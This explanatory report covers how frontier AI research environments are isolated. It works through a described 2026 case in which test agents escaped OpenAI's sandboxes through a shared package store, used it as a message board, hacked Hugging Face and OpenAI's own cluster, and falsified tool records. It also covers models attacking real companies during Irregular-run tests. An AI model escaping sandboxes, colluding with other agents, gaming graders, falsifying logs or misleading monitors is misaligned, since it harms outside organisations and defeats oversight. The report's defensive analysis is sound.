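# Outside oversight of the cloud environments where frontier AI models are trained and tested

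## What are these environments, and what does isolation mean in a rented cloud?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before a model reaches customers, its developer trains and tests it in a research environment, a set of computing systems separate from those that serve the public. Developers often rent these systems. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI's research infrastructure ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024).

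Isolation is the set of controls that stop a program in such an environment from reaching the machine it runs on, the programs running alongside it, the company's internal services or the internet. It drew wide attention after July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. Business Standard reported in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* that rivals including Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own.

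### Why developers give unreleased models tools

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to a command line or a browser and left to work through a task in many steps. Much current training requires the model to act as an agent. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The model needs a computer to practise tasks like the one described in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, where the agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original and could only feed inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs.

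The grader checks the result and may not detect how the agent reached it. OpenAI found cases in which agents had solved a task by probing the infrastructure around it and received the reward. Rewarding such probing can train a model to do it more often.

Developers also run agents in evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One of OpenAI's evaluations, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs it without classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, because it wants to measure the model's maximum ability, which the filters would hide. It also lets some test agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave its own test agents internet access for a similar reason. AISI's *Building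 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that a real attacker would have that access.

OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to break into surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the safeguards from its public product, namely the standing instructions and surrounding software, could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. The figure is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own measurements of its own models. Models in development may also not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes.

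The environment therefore has to provide protection that other safeguards provide elsewhere. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on sandboxing during research because it cannot yet count on the model to behave as intended. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), government guidance for tests with safeguards reduced or disabled, likewise warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

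### One task from launch to deletion

The easiest way to see the parts of a research environment is to follow one task through it. OpenAI described most of these parts in an account of its own systems as they stood before July 2026.

A program called a scheduler starts the task by finding a machine with free capacity and assigning the work to it. OpenAI's 2024 infrastructure used Kubernetes, a common open-source scheduler. The platform then creates a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, for this run alone. Inside the sandbox, the agent has a command line, the Python programming language, a way to install software, and perhaps a browser.

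The sandbox runs on a host machine. In a rented cloud, the host is usually a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and the provider runs several of these on one physical server. There are therefore two layers of isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the host, and different parties may maintain them.

The agent will probably need software packages early in the task. OpenAI ran an internal package store, Artifactory, so that sandboxes could install software without contacting public registries directly. Some workloads could also fetch web pages through a cache governed by central rules. The store and the cache are both shared services, meaning internal systems that many sandboxes can reach.

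The agent needs a credential to use the store, and OpenAI gave many workloads the same one. Sharing a credential is simpler, but operators then cannot tell runs apart in the store's login records or cut off one run without cutting off the rest. The Australian guidance recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

The network boundary surrounds all this and consists of the firewalls and gateways that control where traffic may go. Egress means both the traffic that leaves and any route it can leave by. OpenAI set this boundary separately from the sandbox, and its strictness varied. Some workloads ran with no internet or tools, while others had limited browsing or package installation.

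The platform keeps logs of commands, connections and the model's written reasoning, which people or software must read. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system OpenAI has since built in which detectors watch the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents decide whether a human should step in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the system's overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

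The control plane sits above everything else and consists of the systems and accounts that create, configure and delete cloud resources. The owner of a machine room can isolate it by pulling out a cable, but a cloud customer's boundary consists of settings on somebody else's machines, and any account with the right permissions can change them. A workload that gets hold of such an account can remove the restrictions on itself. OpenAI's repairs after July include controls to stop workloads from altering their own network boundaries, and monitoring of control-plane activity.

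When the run ends, the platform deletes the sandbox and the files in it. Any file the agent wrote to the package store survives, and a later run can read it. If something goes wrong during the run, a person has to be able to stop it. Under the Australian guidance, operators should test their emergency shutdown in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company.

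### Four degrees of isolation

Sandbox designs differ mostly in how they treat the kernel, the core program of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and devices, and other programs reach these through requests called system calls.

A container is the lightest design. It gives a workload its own view of files and processes, but every container on a host uses the same kernel, according to course notes from KodeKloud, a training company. Containers start fast and run almost any ordinary software, but a single flaw in the shared kernel may expose the host and every other container on it.

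Engineers can narrow the opening with a list of rules inside the host kernel about which calls a program may make. This keeps full speed, but gVisor, an open-source sandbox project, warns that a reliable list is extremely hard to write for unknown applications, and an agent that writes and runs its own code is an extreme case. gVisor instead puts a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the workload and the real kernel. Its developers say this is neither a system-call filter nor a virtual machine in the everyday sense, so "filtered kernel interface" is a loose label for it. They also claim, as gVisor (2019) did, that it starts quickly and has a smaller memory overhead than virtual machines. But bunny.net, a cloud provider that uses gVisor, tells customers in *Sandboxing* that gVisor implements only a subset of system calls, so software that needs the others may fail.

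A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel. An intruder who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of the microVM, but needs a second flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine, to threaten the host. Each sandbox needs extra memory and start-up time for its separate kernel, and sandboxes on the same host still share the physical processor.

The last degree of isolation is physical disconnection, with no cable or radio link to any outside network. An OpenAI security engineer, posting anonymously, complained that members of the public demanded this in five to ten comments under nearly every post. He replied, in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), that training draws on many different resources and tools and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a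 former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting the data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

| Degree | What it separates | Cost in speed and convenience | What it leaves shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Each workload's files, processes and resource limits | Very low | Host kernel, processor, any service on the network it can reach |
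| Container with filtered kernel interface | The workload from direct use of the host kernel | Rules that are hard to write, or software that will not run | Host kernel behind a narrower opening, processor, reachable services |
| MicroVM | The workload's kernel from the host's | Memory and start-up time for each extra kernel | Virtualisation software, processor, reachable services |
| Physically disconnected machines | The whole group of machines from outside networks | Staff on site, data and updates carried in by hand | Everything inside the group |

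OpenAI tested some of these isolation layers in the autumn of 2026 by having its strongest models attack its own environments, a practice known as red-teaming. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents escaped from virtual machines through unpatched flaws, and that agents on separate virtual machines passed information through the processor hardware they shared. The company contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, to gVisor and to Kata Containers, a project that runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the effort took hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Breaching these layers therefore takes a lot of computation, at least for now, but even a stronger design needs other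 safeguards in case it fails.

OpenAI has settled on using network and cloud settings to cut its agents' cluster off from the internet, which is less isolation than physical disconnection would provide. Inside the cluster, the agents use virtual machines to browse an "offline world" of stored web pages.

### Keeping intruders out and keeping the model in

Companies have long written about securing their research systems, usually against outsiders who want to break in and steal company property. When OpenAI described its infrastructure in 2024, in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a central concern was protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

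Containment guards against the model itself, which is already inside the environment, holds valid credentials issued by the operator, and has to run code to do its task. Encrypted weights and strict staff logins help a lot against thieves but do almost nothing to contain the model.

Some controls both protect a developer's systems and contain its models, which is probably why people confuse the two aims. NVIDIA's red team lists blocking all egress except to known-good locations among its mandatory controls for agents, and it names remote control by an attacker and data theft as the threats. Both threaten the machine on which the agent runs and the data on it. But the July incident harmed an outsider. By OpenAI's account, its agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. A monitor that watches for the very large outbound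 transfers needed to steal weights could miss a short, harmful request. Evidence that a developer guards its weights well is therefore weak evidence that it can contain a model.

### Why "no direct internet access" is the weaker claim

The workloads in OpenAI's July incident had no direct internet access. OpenAI concluded afterwards that this was not enough, because workloads could still reach shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links that might lead outside.

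"No direct access" means that a sandbox cannot send requests straight to the internet, while "no route" means that it cannot reach the internet even through a chain of other systems. An engineer can check the first by reading the firewall rules for one sandbox. To check the second, the engineer has to list every service the sandbox can reach, then everything those services can reach, and so on, and determine whether each might pass on a request it should refuse. In July, the only system between the sandbox and the internet was a package store. It forwarded requests that it should have rejected, and no second control stopped them.

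gVisor's developers point out in their security documentation that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if a vulnerable service is reachable over the network, and they add that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

Services that people don't usually think of as internet access can also provide routes to the internet. After July, OpenAI removed many connections from its research systems but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reported that OpenAI's red-teaming agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, which resulted in limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network rules. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary that the agents found no route they could easily exploit while concealing their activity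 from the company's monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

An environment has *limited isolation* if it depends on one boundary, or on shared services that many workloads can reach. The term describes how the environment is built, so an environment can have limited isolation for years without an incident. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted roughly the opposite as a design goal, saying that the compromise of a single workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

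The definition includes shared services because a weakness in one is available to every run that can reach it, and because one run can leave things there for the next. A microVM provides strong isolation, but if it can reach a package store that connects to the outside, the isolation is still limited. The definition is broad, and any environment with a common login or logging service partly meets it. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible at present because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Environments differ in how far a compromised service can reach and whether there is an independent control behind it.

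## How did OpenAI's test environment fail in 2026?

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's research environment had limited isolation. Each run had its own container environment, but many of these environments shared one package store, Artifactory, and one credential for it. Some could also use a web cache.

OpenAI intended the environment's controls to stop unauthorised outbound traffic and show which model had contacted which destination, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox. Its agents then found flaws in the store that the company had not known about.

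### Eleven weeks of warnings

The earliest known sign is a file that an agent wrote to the store on 20 April. OpenAI lists the file in a chronology of the incident but doesn't say there whether anyone noticed it at the time.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using material behind several Google Drive links, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to make the store fetch the material, but failed and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. From 13 May, agents in other sandboxes found such notes and added their own. Agents that should have worked separately could now use the store as a message board to trade information. The shared credential already let them write files that the others could read, so they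 didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to make the store forward their requests to the open internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of disallowed internet access. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload, which reached the web through the cache, found six publicly exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a relay program there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, which happened more than six weeks later.

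On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of hacking ability, gained administrator rights over the store because an outdated login function approved a request it should have rejected. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

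The agents kept control of the store for another week, until the volume of their activity made it unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user account, altered settings and added software that let agents run commands on the store. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and the store accepted fewer kinds of request. OpenAI reported the login flaw to JFrog, the store's developer, on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

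OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or what communication between agents might mean. But an internal team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. In July, OpenAI treated the attack on the store much like an ordinary break-in. It closed the hole, replaced the passwords and restarted. It then set the same model to work on the same evaluation again, before it understood why its own test agents had been attacking the store.

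### From the restart to the disclosure

The repairs worked at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public bug-tracking site of an open-source project, and later that day agents set up a new message board. Many of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the first internet route were open.

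On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out through the store instead.

The best independent figures for what followed come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and studied the agents' records from 7 to 13 July on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them communicated on the new board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments that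 agents gave each other.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that allowed changes to users' accounts, and it posted them on the board. From 11 to 13 July, agents combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and obtained administrator-level access to a connected cluster. They moved from a single server to several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent links to the tests.

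Agents worked partly through other companies' systems. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and stored files in an account at another service, which OpenAI does not name. Modal confirmed that nobody had breached the isolation of its platform.

OpenAI and Hugging Face's investigators describe the agents as looking for test materials and solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automatic grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but they believed the grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the intrusion did not raise their scores. If the agents had only wanted answers, OpenAI might have removed the temptation by keeping the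 answers off the internet, but agents that want to know how a grader works have a reason to search anything connected with the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts associated with its package store. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored externally, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

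The alert came more than eleven days after the first internet access following the rebuild, and a separate attack on OpenAI itself triggered it.

### The compromise of OpenAI's own cluster

OpenAI says this second attack played no part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's infrastructure, so the details come from OpenAI's account.

On 19 July, agents in one evaluation noticed that their host machine was running a version of Linux with a recent, publicly documented flaw. They adapted published attack code and took control of the machine. In another run, agents using a different internal model found a copy of the key the store used to sign administrator credentials. Earlier agents had stolen the key on 13 July and left the copy in a part of the store that anyone inside could read without logging in. The later agents could use it to make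 themselves administrators at any time. Deleting rogue accounts would not have kept them out for long, so OpenAI also had to replace the key.

The agents then gained administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. There they obtained credentials for the cloud control plane, including the services that manage secrets and permissions. They read 956 secrets, among them credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to internal machines. These may have exposed a limited part of the research environment to the internet.

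Many organisations wait a while to install a fix after a flaw is announced, because they assume an attacker still has to find a way in. A research environment for agents doesn't have that margin, because the agent is already running on the machine and can check which software version it has. In this case, the agent exploited a published flaw within a day of identifying it. The load balancers also show why control-plane credentials need to be out of reach of anything an agent might compromise from a sandbox.

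OpenAI responded more slowly than the agents acted. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents read the secrets, took over the host machine and created their own privileged workloads during those five and a half hours.

### Why it happened

OpenAI attributes its models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. This fairly describes why the agents misbehaved, but the environment and the people running it are also part of why nothing stopped them for so long.

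The main architectural fault was that sandboxes meant to stay offline relied on a package store, Artifactory, that was itself connected to the internet, with no independent control as a backup. Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand it, Artifactory isn't designed to keep different users' activity separate. Agents could notice other agents' package downloads even before any of them tried to communicate, so fixing individual flaws in the store would not have isolated the runs.

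Several configuration mistakes made things easier for the agents. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential, left an old login function switched on, allowed parts of the store to be read without a login, and ran a host with a publicly known flaw. The company emphasizes the previously unknown flaws that its agents discovered, which no operator could have listed in advance. But the first message board required no flaw, and the weakness in Linux was already public.

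The design of the tasks pushed agents towards the sandbox's boundary. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board. Testers may not know beforehand which tasks can be solved, so including difficult ones isn't a mistake in itself. But an agent with an impossible task, a huge budget and no reason to stop will eventually try everything within reach, including ways out of the sandbox.

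OpenAI reviewed past training and found that the models' probing of the surrounding infrastructure and their more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. Agents also took on goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it considered this outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop transfers of private data.

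Some agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The two findings may concern different records or use different definitions of changing a log. Either way, anyone who reads transcripts to check whether isolation held needs a second record, kept by systems that the agent cannot influence.

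The last group of causes lies in OpenAI's response. The company did not act on the warnings of May and June. It already had software that monitored models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but the software did not cover these evaluations.

OpenAI judged these decisions differently in two documents it published on 26 August. The technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The road ahead* says that they "should have". The record seems to me to support the second wording, at least from 27 June onwards.

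The 27 June case is harder to judge. Hacking is the task in ExploitGym, so a network scan during a run may have looked like ordinary test behaviour. But the responders had also established that agents were using the store as a way into the network, which the task did not require.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, moved all research sandboxes into microVMs and at first denied them any outbound network access. It cut the private links between the sandboxes and the web cache, and later removed the package store from the environment. It also shut down the family of models behind the attack. Staff reported that the shutdown was complete by 23 July, but on 29 July OpenAI found one more version of the model still in light use, so it evidently did not have a full list of where the model was running.

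The table gives the main changes as OpenAI described them in August.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Status in August 2026, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVMs for research sandboxes | Agents took control of host machines | Required since 20 July |
| Two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | Only the store stood between agents and the internet | Protecting high-risk workloads, with wider work still under way |
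| Removal of the package store | Agents used it as an internet route and a message board | Complete |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Monitors did not cover the July evaluations | Required for training and evaluations with tools, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Faster shutdown | Runs continued after staff had seen warnings | New rules for staff in force, with automatic shutdown still in development |

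Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July the agents took over the cluster several hours after the first alert, so a pause within about an hour would probably have been fast enough, though it may be too slow for a faster model.

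OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had used hindsight from this incident to improve the monitors it used to review past runs, so success on this case is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch behaviour nobody has seen yet.

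The claims about the new architecture also come from OpenAI. The company says that CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate its main findings about the incident, and that OpenAI's internal safety bodies reviewed the repairs. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the planned repairs.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them against attacks. When it resumed smaller training runs, it kept its largest planned run on hold.

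### The September recurrence and the second pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that gave a research model limited access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives more detail, but its details need some caution because the article appears to be machine-written and its version of the July events does not match OpenAI's. According to Forkast, the environment failed to restrict the service that translates web addresses into network addresses, and the agent used this gap to query a public chatbot during an information-search task that did not permit internet access.

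Forkast reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic system that should have stopped the run then failed. Forkast quotes OpenAI as saying that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. California alleges something similar in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November, putting the delay at another two hours.

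OpenAI had become better at noticing an escape. In July, noticing one had taken more than eleven days, and even then the alert was about something else. The weak point was now stopping the agent, which took several times longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for its staff in August. Forkast says a later review also found that the monitors had missed further attempts to use the same route.

The incident also casts doubt on how widely OpenAI applied its August network design, which it had described as having two independent layers of protection for high-risk workloads. According to Forkast, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers after 20 September, either of which would have prevented the escape. Both layers were therefore missing or ineffective on this route. OpenAI may not yet have extended the design to every training run, or it may have overlooked the address service when applying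 it. In either case, a description of the architecture would not have been enough to tell whether a given run was isolated.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, after security testing, repairs and improvements to the monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, together with the offline training environment and the results of its red-teaming.

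OpenAI's review of past activity has gone well beyond Hugging Face. By late October, The Straits Times reports, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the July intrusion the most severe such activity it has identified. It says it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using illegitimate strategies to solve hard tasks.

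On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

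## Did other developers and testers have the same problem?

Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also acted against real organisations during tests that outside bodies ran in 2026. Most of these tests took place in environments run by Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that examines unreleased models for security risks, and another took place at AISI, the UK government's tester. The models did not have to break a barrier to reach the internet in any of these tests, because the connection was already open.

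### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

The Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to reread transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations for signs that a model had reached the internet. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI made its role in the intrusion public. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs.

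Irregular had built the environment in all three cases. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic intended them to have no internet access and said so in the prompt, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. It also writes of a "misunderstanding" between the two, which may mean that they had different ideas about whether the machines should be online, not just that someone got a setting wrong. Irregular does sometimes give models controlled internet access on purpose. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers, so part of the problem was probably that the companies had not clearly agreed what the models should be able to access.

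Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious in its impact. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the domain of a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

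In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

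The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the activity themselves. Anthropic notified them and Irregular on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

Anthropic says checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls keeping models off the internet during tests a matter of "basic control measures". Because the connection was open, a single attempt to load an outside web page from the test machine would probably have exposed it.

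Anthropic's first count was too low. In July, it had used an AI agent to search for transcripts, and the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had asked METR to investigate, and gathering files for that inquiry led it to find the missed tests in August, before METR had examined anything. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this in September, about eight months after it happened. By then it had also searched roughly 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and had found no further incidents of similar severity.

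Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to think they were in a simulation. It later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. It still holds that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

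Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only around 1% of the model's actions. The monitor, itself a language model, missed so many because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, catch this behaviour reliably. Even so, a model's explanations can mislead a monitor that reads them, but they don't affect a plain record of which outside addresses a machine has contacted.

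### The same tester, three more developers

Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July of an incident involving OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August. These models were also doing capture-the-flag exercises, and a misconfiguration had again given them internet access after they were told they had none. In one test, the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. The model got into the real website through a basic security flaw and used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

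Meta confirmed its own case in the first week of August. In a statement that Willison quotes from CNN, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model Muse Spark internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* adds that the model modified part of that company's internal environment. Meta promised to publish a report after its investigation, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

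Google took much longer to say anything. Its model Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. In one test, Gemini had to get information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and it guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two, it found credentials in public repositories and used them to enter real companies' systems. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and it also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

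*Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google didn't think it had to tell the public, because the model had done no damage and had stopped in all three cases. But Gemini had already entered other companies' systems by the time it stopped, and a model that stops once may not stop again. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from different points in the same transcript, it went on attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. Google would need to run a similar experiment before it could treat Gemini's stopping as a safeguard.

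The dates suggest that all these discoveries go back to Anthropic's review. Anthropic, one of Irregular's customers, was alarmed by a competitor's accident and went back through its logs. It contacted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular warned the other developers over the following days. By then, the fault had been letting models attack outsiders since at least January.

### How much the Irregular cases have in common

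Irregular wrote in August that all the public disclosures concerned "the same underlying issue", that this issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and that the incidents were not materially separate. Anthropic's account doesn't fit this, because each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario and only the Opus 4.7 incident depended on a company's name. Irregular's post focuses on that incident and doesn't discuss the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets.

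The companies' statements establish that every Irregular case involved an internet connection that was supposed to be closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each say this about their own cases. For Google's case, the information comes from an Irregular spokesperson, who described it as the same problem that had affected the other developers, in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

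Anthropic's Opus 4.7 runs, OpenAI's case and one of Google's three breaches also involved the same company name. Irregular confirms that the name affected several customers but doesn't identify the website. Gemini probably reached the same one, but this is unconfirmed. A better choice of name would have spared one company, but not the security company whose systems Mythos 5 entered.

It isn't clear whether a single faulty setting left the connections open. Anthropic's incidents began in January and Google's happened in May. One setting may have stayed wrong throughout, or Irregular may have repeated the mistake as it built new environments. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He also pointed out that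 Irregular had given no dates and no criteria that an outsider could use to check its improvements.

Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been in total either. It said it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but it had told Google about the Gemini breaches weeks earlier, and Google had not yet commented publicly. Readers of the post could not have known that a fourth developer was involved.

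The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents falls outside this group, although The Irish Times says Irregular was central to that breach too. The attack happened during an evaluation that OpenAI ran in its own research environment, and OpenAI describes the incidents at Irregular and AISI as separate.

In its defence, Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's July rate is lower, at six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But both figures count only attacks on outsiders. Isolation also failed in any run where the internet was open and the model happened not to use it, and Irregular doesn't say how many of those there were.

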